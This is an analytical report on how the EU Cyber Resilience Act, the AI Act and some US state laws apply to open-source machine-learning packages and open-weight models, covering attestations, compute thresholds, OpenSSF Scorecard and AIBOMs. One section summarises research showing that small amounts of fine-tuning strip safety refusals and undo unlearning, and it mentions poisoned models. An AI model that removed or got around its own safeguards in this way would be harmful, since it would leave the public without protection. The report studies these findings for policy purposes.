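- **How the Commission would set it up.** It could adopt a delegated act, which is a supplementary law that the Commission makes under powers in the main one. It could also request a European cybersecurity certification scheme, according to recital 21 as Springlex (2024) reproduces it.

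The Eclipse Foundation's Open Regulatory Compliance (ORC) Working Group wants attestations to raise money for open-source projects. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) describes a scheme with several levels, in which projects choose whether to take part and how far to go. A basic attestation would be free, and manufacturers could fund continuing security work by paying each project directly and openly. The statement compares repeated compliance requests to a "denial-of-service attack" on maintainers, but gives no figures on how many requests they receive.

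Neag disagrees with much of this. Maintainers usually can't control how a company configures their package, so a signed statement could draw them into disputes over a product they never saw. Neag also fears a "pay-to-comply" system in which well-funded projects look trustworthy and the rest look unreliable, whatever the quality of their code. As a precedent, Neag cites the US government's attestation form for software suppliers. When some people suggested using it for open-source projects too, open-source communities almost universally rejected it.

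A more basic problem for AI packages is that frequent releases soon make an attestation out of date. As Neag points out, an attestation describes particular code at a particular time. It could instead cover the project's practices, such as how it reviews changes and answers vulnerability reports. That would stay accurate for longer, but a manufacturer would learn less from it about the version in its product.

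The working group's members have also argued over who should be allowed to issue attestations. On the Eclipse Foundation's mailing list in October 2025, one participant asked why projects or stewards should control who issues them, when a manufacturer may already commission a private assessment from anyone. According to another message on the list, organisations with no connection to the developers could not produce reliable attestations, because they might not know enough about how the project builds its software.

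Allowing only stewards to issue attestations would exclude many projects. Hundreds of thousands of widely used JavaScript and Rust packages have no steward, according to the abstract of a 2026 FOSDEM talk, *Can security attestations deliver on their promise to simplify due diligence*. The abstract gives no figure for Python or machine-learning packages. scikit-learn, whose steward is uncertain, could also be excluded. Allowing outsiders to issue attestations would include these packages, but would probably cost more because an outsider would have to learn the code first.

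Another question on the list was whether one manufacturer could use an attestation that another had obtained. If so, most companies would have little reason to pay, since they could wait for a competitor to do it. Preventing reuse might bring projects more money, but companies would then pay repeatedly for the same check, which Article 25 is supposed to prevent. The free basic level in the ORC proposal would settle the question for simple information, but not for the paid levels.

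Progress on attestations has been slow. In September 2025, *CRA-Attestations Creation Review* (Black, 2025) proposed a project to recommend what attestations should contain and how to issue and authenticate them. GitHub, Red Hat, the Apache Software Foundation and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, were among the interested parties. The working group was still meeting regularly on the subject in July 2026, as the list's index for that month shows. The Commission called attestations a priority in June 2026 but was still waiting for a consultant's final report (European Commission, *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products*, 2026). A company preparing for December 2027 should not assume attestations will be available.

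### Public and industry money for maintainers

Some public and industry funds already pay for maintenance. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses federal money to commission work on basic open-source software, including OpenBLAS, which does fast matrix arithmetic for NumPy and scikit-learn. Alpha-Omega, a fund that large technology companies finance through the Linux Foundation, has paid for a security developer at the Python Software Foundation. That developer's work can help every machine-learning project that publishes on PyPI, but it doesn't give any of them another code reviewer.

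Both funds started in 2022, two years before the Act became law, and the French public money that benefited scikit-learn also came from outside the Act. None of this money is therefore evidence that integrators' legal duties bring in resources.

In its Open Source Strategy of June 2026, the EU plans its own fund, the Open Source Maintenance Instrument, as part of its next long-term budget. The Commission will also draw up a list of critical dependencies to guide funding decisions, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI welcomes the European Union's "Tech Sovereignty" package*. NumPy would be an obvious candidate for the list, since so much other software relies on it.

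The Commission estimates that public and private investors would need to spend about €2 billion over seven years on all the strategy's measures, including skills programmes and support for start-ups, according to The DropTimes' *EU Open Source Strategy Backs Public Code With Procurement and Maintenance Measures*. The €2 billion is not a fund for maintainers. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open source, had asked the EU to use attestations to fund projects. The Commission promised to speed up the attestation programmes but did not explicitly mention funding.

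### Whether integrators' duties will help projects

Supporters of the Act hope that integrators will send money and engineering time to the projects they use. The duty to share fixes is the best reason to expect some help. A company that has paid an engineer to repair PyTorch must now offer the repair to everyone else, and a tested patch helps a maintainer far more than a questionnaire does. However, Article 13 doesn't require a company to pay a project or review anyone else's code, and maintainers must still examine each patch on top of their existing work.

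Duplicate reports are likely too. A company needn't report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainers already know about it, which is easy once an advisory is public. Before then, a careful project keeps reports private, so ten companies that find the same flaw may each have to report it. Maintainers could reduce the work with a standard reply, but someone would still have to recognise that the reports describe the same flaw.

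Some companies will be able to keep their patches private. A company that permanently forks vLLM and stops taking updates from the project has no duty to report a flaw upstream, even if vLLM still contains it. Similarly, a company that found a flaw in code that SGLang had adapted from vLLM would have to tell SGLang's maintainers but not vLLM's. Authorities may also struggle to notice that a company hasn't shared a patch, because they would have to compare the product's code with the public version.

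Many heavy users of AI packages have no obligations under Article 13. A hospital that runs vLLM for its own staff isn't selling a product. A company that offers a chatbot only through a website is usually outside the Act too, even if it runs vLLM on thousands of machines and has its own engineers to patch it. But if the company also sells an app that customers install and that needs those servers to work, its server software is part of the product under the draft guidance, and the company must exercise due diligence over the third-party components in it.

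## Openly released language models

The office assistant in the earlier example needs a language model as well as packages. Many firms would choose an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A firm that finds a flaw in vLLM can read the code, fix the flaw and send the fix to the maintainers. A fault in the model is much harder to repair, and it isn't clear under EU law who should try to repair it.

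### Why software rules fit models badly

A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and a reviewer can't read them to find out why the model gives a certain answer or whether someone planted a hidden behaviour. The closest thing to source code is the training data and training code, and many publishers of open-weight models release neither. Even if they had both, most volunteers couldn't get enough computing time to retrain a large model.

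Garberding (2026), in *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*, compares four ways to repair a model.

| Repair | Time needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of the model | Hours | Filter the symptoms only |
| Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples | Days | Reduces the risk but doesn't remove it |
| Machine unlearning, which tries to make the model forget specific material | Still at the research stage | Unclear |
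| Full retraining | Weeks to months | Could work |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" but does not specify a number of days. A firm could add a guardrail to its own product within hours, but that would not protect anyone who downloaded the same weights and runs them without the guardrail.

Even if unlearning worked, it might not satisfy the EU's AI Act. The Act sets rules for the training data of high-risk systems, and *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) interprets them as applying to the dataset itself. On that reading, unlearning in the finished model would not remedy a breach.

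A publisher that discovers a fault in a released model can replace the file on its website but can't recall copies already downloaded, and usually doesn't know who has them. Package users can often just install the new version, but someone who has fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, partly accounts for how little developers can monitor an open-weight model after release. It encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on clear documentation (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026).

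### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model normally qualifies if it generates language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many operations, so most well-known open language models qualify.

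The Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider's location makes little difference because, as *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out, the Act covers any model made available in the EU, for example through Hugging Face.

| Duty of a general-purpose model's provider | Does it apply to an openly licensed model? |
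|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No, below systemic risk |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No, below systemic risk |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No, below systemic risk |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Only at systemic risk, and then in full |

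To qualify for the exemptions, the provider must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The provider also must not make money from the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider loses the exemptions if it charges for commercial use or collects personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data only for security. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission, so the model probably doesn't qualify, even though its weights are easy to download.

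The exemptions don't apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Providers of these models have extra duties, including protecting the model from theft, which matters for an open model only until its weights are public.

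These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that ignore them. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment to the Act left the duties unchanged, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms.

The amendment did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 for most stand-alone ones. Under Article 25(4) of those rules, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each supplier of its tools and components about the information and help that the supplier will give. Anyone who publishes tools or components under an open-source licence is exempt, so PyTorch's maintainers don't need to sign one.

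That exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act requires a university that publishes an open model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, although another part of the Act exempts the same university from giving those companies documentation. The university could argue that it only published a file and didn't supply it to any particular company. The Act doesn't specify whether publishing a file counts as supplying it.

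Openly licensed AI *systems*, meaning applications rather than bare models, are largely outside the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under its transparency rules or do something it prohibits. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendment also prohibits systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a system that wasn't designed for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), if users get around the safeguards, the provider must respond with measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the recitals give "open-source releases" as an example. Legislators apparently accepted that a provider can't correct copies it no longer controls.

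### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

People often fine-tune open models to adapt them to a language, a profession or a style of conversation. The European Commission treats someone who does this as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes this threshold as an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still decide differently in a particular case.

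Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the company uses about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Volunteers then collect 100 million tokens of medical conversations and fine-tune the model on them, going through the data three times.

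| | Tokens processed | Computing power (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Volunteers' fine-tune | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The volunteers use about 1/17,000 of the computation needed to reach the threshold. A modern data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish their work in ten hours and would take 19 years to reach the threshold.

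Many companies don't publish how much computing power they used to train their models. In that case, the threshold for someone who modifies a model is one-third of a fixed figure, which is 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For the volunteers, this lowers the threshold to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of what it would be if the company had published its figures. Their fine-tune still uses less than 1/2,000 of the lower threshold.

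The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the computing-power threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers whose modifications do reach it have to document only their own changes and new training data. This is a generous and sensible approach to volunteers' paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

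### How well safeguards survive modification

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. By 2023 researchers had shown that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo this training, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken it. The medical volunteers might therefore publish a less safe model without intending to.

More recent attempts to build stronger safeguards have had mixed results. In early 2025, Che and colleagues tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and could undo the best of them within 16 steps of fine-tuning. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, by a large group of experts, also concluded that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on company-hosted models.

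Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. In August 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported filtering certain biological information out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that subject, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. They could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so the method can't help with models that are already public.

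OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released the same month. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. This version was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it was right to measure what the model could do once someone had removed its safeguards.

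The EleutherAI experiment used 300 million tokens, coincidentally the same number as the volunteers' fine-tune above. Even a model built to resist tampering has therefore been tested against only a tiny fraction of the training that would make a modifier a provider under the AI Act.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a weights file

A weights file can fall under the Cyber Resilience Act only if it counts as software. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic system that "consists of computer code", according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). It is debatable whether a weights file meets that definition.

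The case against treating model weights as code rests on the word's ordinary meaning. In its March 2026 draft guidance, the European Commission explained that computer code can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Weights are neither, since a program reads them as data, much as a spreadsheet program reads a table. Microchip's *Securing the Intangibles*, a chip maker's guide that cites the final July guidance, gives the same two meanings.

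Supporters of the wider reading can answer that the weights determine almost everything a chatbot does. An attacker can change the product's behaviour as surely by tampering with the weights as by changing the code, so a security law that did not cover such tampering would miss its purpose. Publishers also rarely release weights alone. inno3's *Open source and AI* concludes that an "AI model" in the AI Act means the combination of the architecture, the weights and the code that runs them. That conclusion concerns a different law, but a download that includes such code does contain software, as does a model file that can run commands.

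The firm with the office assistant sells a complete product, which the Act covers, and its risk assessment must deal with the model whether or not the weights count as software or hardware. *AI in every product*, a note by the law firm CMS, treats any business that sells a product containing an AI model as a manufacturer, whether it uses an open model or a commercial service. However, the Act defines a component as software or hardware. If weights are neither, the firm's specific duties to check third-party components and report their flaws to the maintainers don't clearly extend to the model.

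Whether weights count as software matters more to the publisher of the weights. It has no duties under the Act for a file that contains only weights unless weights are software. If they are, it's unclear which models are open source, because the Act's definition requires openly shared source code and nobody has settled what a model's source code is. A company that gave away weights to attract customers to its paid services could count as a manufacturer and have to provide at least five years of security updates for a file it can't easily fix. A non-profit that withheld its training data might not qualify as a steward. Treating weights as software would protect users only if the Commission also explained how publishers could comply.

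The European Commission is preparing separate guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together. In June 2026 it was tentatively aiming to adopt the guidance by the end of the year. The subjects it listed included security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting, but not the status of model weights. Under existing law, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements already counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

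### Revenue thresholds in California and New York

Two American state laws more clearly exclude community developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both concern frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

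Volunteer groups fall below the revenue threshold, as do most universities and foundations. California places some lighter duties, including a short public report at release, on every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. A rich charity that trained one would therefore have these duties, but charities normally use too little computing power to reach the computing threshold. California counts only the computing power that a developer itself used, so volunteers who fine-tune a frontier model don't have to add the original company's total to their own.

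A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small developers paperwork. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a powerful model and stay below the threshold.

### Three cases of shared responsibility

The table shows how the EU rules apply to three common ways of producing an open model. Only the company in the third row is assumed to make money from the results.

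| Case | Provider under the AI Act | Position under the Cyber Resilience Act | Who could repair a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public consortium trains a model | Usually the consortium's coordinator | Possibly a steward, if weights are software | The consortium, while it has staff and computing time |
| An individual merges several models | Probably nobody, for the merged version | Outside the Act | The individual, by mixing again from better parts |
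| Volunteers fine-tune a company's model | The company, for the original only | Volunteers outside, unless they form a legal entity; the company's position depends on the status of weights | The company for the original, then the volunteers for their version |

Apertus is an example of the first case. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one-sixteenth of the American threshold. The consortium therefore has to deal with copyright and summarise its training content, but little else. Responsibility is fairly clear as long as the partners keep working together, but public projects often have funding for only a few years, and neither Act obliges anyone to pay for retraining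 afterwards.

Merging combines the weights of several related models without any training, for example by averaging them. Averaging three models of 8 billion parameters takes tens of billions of operations, hundreds of millions of times fewer than the volunteers' small fine-tune. A threshold based on training therefore can't catch a merge, however much the result differs from the original models. The merged model may combine the work of a company, a university and a dozen anonymous hobbyists, none of whom tested the combination. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that models which build on one another are already straining the Act's assumptions about who supplies what to whom. It also warns of gaps when a serious incident involves a model below systemic risk, because that model's provider has few duties to help.

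In the third case, the two Acts measure change differently. The AI Act uses computing power, while the Cyber Resilience Act uses a test of "substantial modification", which, as Orrick explains, depends on how the change affects the product's purpose, security risks or compliance. Ten hours of fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals is negligible under the first test but could be substantial under the second. CMS goes further and calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of substantial modification. That seems too broad for fine-tuning that only changes the model's tone. Volunteers who supply their version for free wouldn't become manufacturers anyway, but a company might if it fine-tuned the model in a product already on the market and then sold the result.

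Garberding ends with a similar chain, in which a start-up fine-tunes Llama and another company puts the result in a product, and leaves open who should be responsible for it. Under the current rules, the seller of the finished product has most of the responsibility in all three cases, even though it may know least about how the model was made. The seller can reduce the risk by choosing models with a documented history. If the model is a merge made by an anonymous individual, the seller may have to rely entirely on its own tests.

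### Stricter rules or more openness

The main argument for stricter rules is that a release is irreversible. A company that hosts its model can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, but a publisher of weights can do none of this after release. The evidence on fine-tuning suggests that determined users will remove most safeguards. The harm could also reach people who never chose to use the model. In June 2026 the Commission told its expert group on product cybersecurity that frontier models able to find and exploit software flaws had raised significant concerns. If open models acquire similar abilities, attackers will be able to use them without being monitored.

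*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues the opposite, that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and repeat each other's tests on identical weights. EleutherAI could compare filtered and unfiltered versions of a model because it controlled the whole training process, and few outsiders have that control over a commercial model. Integrators also benefit because, as CMS observes, an update by a commercial provider can change a product's security overnight, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until the integrator replaces it.

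When a publisher releases only a model's weights, researchers can test how the model behaves, but without the training data they may not discover that someone poisoned the model. The case for openness is therefore stronger for a project like Apertus, which publishes its training methods and data sources, than for a company that releases only weights.

*Beyond the Binary* notes that developers still have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release weights. Rules that take effect after publication can do little, and lowering the one-third threshold would mostly burden hobbyists. It would make more sense to require developers of highly capable models to test a deliberately modified version before deciding whether to release the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

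## Requirements that a volunteer project can meet and prove

A volunteer project can struggle to prove that it meets a broad requirement, such as the one in EN 304 223 on secure supply-chain processes. It is much easier to show that nobody can change a package's main branch without a pull request, because the code-hosting site enforces that rule.

OpenSSF has written more specific requirements. Its Baseline lists what a project must do, and its Best Practices Badge goes to projects that answer a questionnaire about their practices. Its Scorecard program checks a project's public records and calculates a score out of ten.

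### The three levels of the Baseline

The current version of OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) dates from 28 August and has 41 controls, divided into 64 requirements. The level a project should aim for depends on how many maintainers and users it has.

| Level | Intended projects | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any project | 24 | Multi-factor login for sensitive settings; no direct changes to the main branch; a published security contact |
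| 2 | Code projects with at least two maintainers and a few regular users | 19 | Automated tests before accepting a change; signed releases; a disclosure policy with a response time |
| 3 | Code projects with many regular users | 21 | Approval of each change by someone other than its author; a threat model; a notice of when security fixes will end |

A lone maintainer could meet most of level 1 by changing a few settings on GitHub and adding some short files. Level 2 takes more judgement, since it includes assessing the software's most likely and most damaging security problems. For scikit-learn, that assessment should cover pickle files.

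A package that one person maintains for a million users belongs at Level 3, but it can't meet that level's rule on approving changes until a second person joins. Users should know about the risk of changes that no second person has approved, but the maintainer can't remove that risk by working harder.

The Baseline has counterparts to six of the nine requirements applied earlier to a volunteer project: the inventory, threat modelling, testing, hashes, the reporting policy and the end-of-support notice. It omits security training, a rehearsed incident plan and the origin of training data. Omitting the incident plan is the hardest to justify, given the risk of stolen passwords.

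A project can show that its maintainers have had training. In June 2025, scikit-learn took part in a three-week security course that GitHub ran for more than 90 maintainers from 52 projects. But GitHub chose the participants, so other projects can't be sure of getting a place.

### What counts as proof

Projects may simply declare that they meet the Baseline, according to OpenSSF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outsiders can check many of the requirements, but some depend on settings that only a project's administrators can see.

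Multi-factor login is among the best defences against stolen passwords, but Scorecard doesn't check for it because GitHub and GitLab keep the information private. OpenSSF thinks they are probably right to, since a public list of unprotected accounts would help attackers. Integrators therefore have to trust the maintainers or rely on the platforms' own rules. PyPI, for example, has required two-factor login since 2024.

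Software can't yet check most of the other requirements either. *Scorecard v6* (justaugustus, 2026), a plan that OpenSSF accepted in March 2026, would make Scorecard report whether a project passes each Baseline requirement, fails it or can't be judged. A draft analysis for the plan compared Scorecard's existing tests with the 59 requirements in the February version of the Baseline. The tests fully covered 8 requirements, partly covered 17 and did not cover 31, while the other 3 could not be observed from outside. Eddie Knight, a Baseline maintainer, objected that the plan would duplicate code from a separate scanner that already checks projects against the Baseline.

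Dozens of projects reached the Baseline and published their first formal threat models with organised help during Security Slam, a 2026 event, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources*. These projects chose to take part, so their success doesn't show how a typical volunteer project would manage.

### How the Baseline relates to the Cyber Resilience Act and NIST's framework

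For most controls, the Baseline lists related passages in laws and other standards. OpenSSF warns that these are only references and that meeting a control doesn't necessarily mean progress toward meeting the related passage. Some passages match their controls much more closely than others.

| Baseline control | Related part of the Cyber Resilience Act | Related part of NIST's SSDF |
|---|---|---|
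| Multi-factor login for maintainers | Protecting a product against unauthorised access | Protecting code from tampering |
| A way to report defects | Handling vulnerabilities | Finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Signed releases | None listed | Letting users verify a release |
| A notice of when security updates end | Security updates | None listed |

In the first row, the control fits NIST's framework well, since both protect the project's code, but the Act's requirement concerns the finished product. Multi-factor login for every Ray maintainer would not have stopped Ray clusters from accepting jobs from strangers. A manufacturer can use a project's Baseline results in its due diligence, but it has to test the product's own access controls separately.

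OpenSSF also expects the Baseline to reduce repetitive security requests to maintainers, but it will do so only if integrators accept a published answer in place of their own questionnaires.

### The Best Practices Badge

The Badge is older than the Baseline and has passing, silver and gold levels. Some criteria in OpenSSF's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (All Levels)* are very basic, such as a website that explains what the software does. Others concern security more directly. To pass, a project must have at least one main developer who knows how to design secure software, reply to vulnerability reports within 14 days, and leave no publicly known flaw of medium or higher severity unfixed for more than 60 days.

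These terms suit volunteers much better than ETSI's training for "all staff" or its suggested 48-hour response. The gold level is harder to reach because it requires at least two significant contributors who don't work for the same organisation. Projects write their own answers, and the website publishes them, so a user who doubts an answer can look for evidence.

The same website records Baseline levels. When the Baseline changed in February 2026, OpenSSF marked the new level 1 criteria as "future" and didn't enforce them until 1 June. Volunteers need this kind of notice because they may work on a project only at weekends.

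### How Scorecard calculates its mark

Scorecard requires no work from maintainers. OpenSSF scans a million projects with it every week, and anyone can run it on others. Each check produces a score from 0 to 10. The overall mark is a weighted average, in which a critical-risk check counts for 10, a high-risk one for 7.5, a medium-risk one for 5 and a low-risk one for 2.5:

overall mark = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

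OpenSSF (2026) gave XGBoost, a package that builds prediction models from decision trees, an overall score of 6.3 in a result dated 12 May 2026. The table shows how the 16 checks that returned a score combine into that number.

| Risk | Weight | Checks | Points scored | Weight × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| High | 7.5 | 7 | 48 of 70 | 360 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 9 of 40 | 45 |
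| Low | 2.5 | 4 | 30 of 40 | 75 |
| Total | | 16 | | 580 |

The weights of the 16 checks add up to 92.5, and 580 ÷ 92.5 is 6.3. Two other checks returned no result, so the average excludes them.

XGBoost runs Scorecard itself, so its score includes three checks that the weekly scan leaves out to save computing costs. It got full marks on all three. Without them its score would have been 5.7, so scores from a project's own runs and from the weekly scan aren't directly comparable.

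### Three packages compared

The results below come from packages that are controlled in different ways. Nineteen maintainers run scikit-learn. XGBoost is a community project with contributors from many companies. TorchRec, a package for recommendation systems, began at Meta and is now in PyTorch's GitHub organisation. The scikit-learn and TorchRec results are from Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data about open-source projects.

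| | scikit-learn | XGBoost | TorchRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of result | 11 August 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 11 August 2025 |
| Overall mark | 9.5 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Checks scoring zero | Badge | Signed releases, known vulnerabilities, fuzzing, static analysis, pinned dependencies, badge | Fuzzing, static analysis, pinned dependencies, security policy and probably the badge |
| Checks without a result | Six of 15 | Two of 18 | Not listed |

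TorchRec scored 0 out of 40 on medium-risk checks in the Ecosyste.ms summary, which means that four of the five checks scored zero. The fifth, on packaging, probably returned no result, as it did for the other two projects when it found nothing. TorchRec also scored only 30 out of 60 on high-risk checks, despite full marks for code review and for keeping compiled programs out of its source code.

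scikit-learn's 9.5 looks excellent, but it rests on nine checks. Scorecard reported that it found no releases, dependencies or automated workflows, although scikit-learn regularly publishes releases and depends on NumPy. If the six missing checks had all scored zero, the mark would have been 5.1. If they had all scored ten, it would have been 9.7. An integrator that compared only the overall marks could easily overestimate how much safer scikit-learn is than XGBoost.

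The zeros also differ in how much they matter for security:

- **Fuzzing** matters for XGBoost because its core is written in C++ and so is prone to memory errors.
- **A security policy** tells researchers where to report a flaw privately. TorchRec could probably fix this zero by adding one file.
- **Signed releases** help users detect a file that someone has replaced, provided that they check the signature.
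- **Pinned dependencies** fix the exact version of each tool that builds the package. XGBoost had pinned only 5 of 122. If an attacker changed one of the others, the next build could run the attacker's code. XGBoost limits the damage by giving its automated workflows read-only access to the source code.
- **Known vulnerabilities** sounds alarming, since Scorecard listed 75 for XGBoost. But many are old flaws in other packages, such as NumPy and setuptools. Scorecard seems to have counted them because XGBoost's files don't rule out the old versions, which new users would rarely install.
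- **The badge** has no direct effect on security. A zero only means that the project hasn't applied.

Scorecard can also be wrong in a project's favour. It credited XGBoost with contributors from 57 organisations, but the list contains Nvidia three times and an entry that reads "software engineer at @deepmind".

Scorecard does not check how a package loads model files or who may connect to its server, so its results reveal little about two of the main weaknesses in machine-learning packages. For example, a malicious pickle file would be just as dangerous to scikit-learn's users if the project had the maximum score of ten.

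### Whether the marks predict security

In 2023 Nusrat Zahan and colleagues tested whether Scorecard results predict how many vulnerabilities people report in a package. They built five statistical models from data on npm and PyPI packages. Code review, active maintenance, branch protection and a security policy were the most useful predictors. But the models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

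A higher mark probably doesn't make a package less secure. Popular packages tend to have better procedures and also attract more researchers who look for flaws. A neglected package may have no reported vulnerabilities because nobody has examined it.

A 2025 follow-up study of npm packages used different measures. Projects with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies faster, and a causal analysis supported both findings. These projects also seemed to fix vulnerable dependencies sooner, but the causal analysis suggested that other project characteristics, such as size, might explain the difference.

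Both studies can be right, because a well-run project may receive many reports and leave few of them open. Scorecard therefore seems more useful for judging how well a package is maintained than for estimating how many flaws it contains. Neither study focused on machine-learning packages, and npm's JavaScript packages have little in common with a C++ project such as llama.cpp.

### Lists of software components

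A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When a flaw becomes public, a company can search its SBOMs to find affected products. The most widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security charity OWASP.

A project can usually generate an SBOM automatically during a build. At level 1, the Baseline requires only a list of direct dependencies, where the packaging system supports one. At level 3, compiled files must come with a full SBOM, though even a full SBOM can miss copied code.

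An AIBOM adds information about models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX for this purpose. The group formed in 2021 and held weekly online meetings that anyone could join. By May 2024, 92 people, including developers, researchers, product managers and lawyers, had attended at least one of its 82 meetings. Only 20 had attended more than six, so a much smaller number of people probably did most of the work.

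The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. To keep a field, members had to agree that it was necessary and relevant and that SPDX could represent it. They made only a few fields compulsory, choosing information that real projects were likely to have. During a year of public consultation that began in May 2023, the group received 20 pull requests and accepted 16. SPDX 3.0 came out in April 2024 with the new fields.

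This process was far more open to volunteers than the European committees are. Anyone could propose a change on GitHub, much as they would for a package. But attending regularly still took an hour a week for years.

### How the researchers validated the AIBOM

Rajbahadur and colleagues tested the result in four ways:

1. They compared it with laws and ethical standards. It could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information that they took from the EU AI Act's registration rules. It had no explicit way to record who took part in testing.
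2. They extracted 46 requirements from eight studies on uses such as licence compliance and supply-chain management. The AIBOM could represent all of them. Members of two working groups broadly approved of the analysis but said a line-by-line review would need more time.
3. They interviewed ten practitioners from outside the group, without showing them the proposed fields. The AIBOM covered everything the practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment, which the group had left for a later version.
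4. A large multinational software company tried it between June and September 2024. The AIBOM could supply every field in the company's ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards, which are short documents describing a model.

The first three tests show that the format can hold the information people want, but not that projects have it. The company's trial came closer to testing that, and found that automatic tools could fill in only 40% of the fields for models from other suppliers. None of the tests measured whether an AIBOM helps anyone find or fix a vulnerability faster.

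For volunteers, the missing information is a bigger problem than the format.

| Information | Can a community project supply it? |
|---|---|
| Name, version, licence and download location | Yes, usually automatically |
| Software dependencies | Mostly, though copied code may be missing |
| Training settings and energy use | Only for training it carried out |
| Origin of the data and how people collected it | Only for data it collected, or where the supplier has published the details |
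| Known biases and limitations | Partly, from its own tests and users' reports |
| Safety risks in a particular product | No, the integrator has to assess these |

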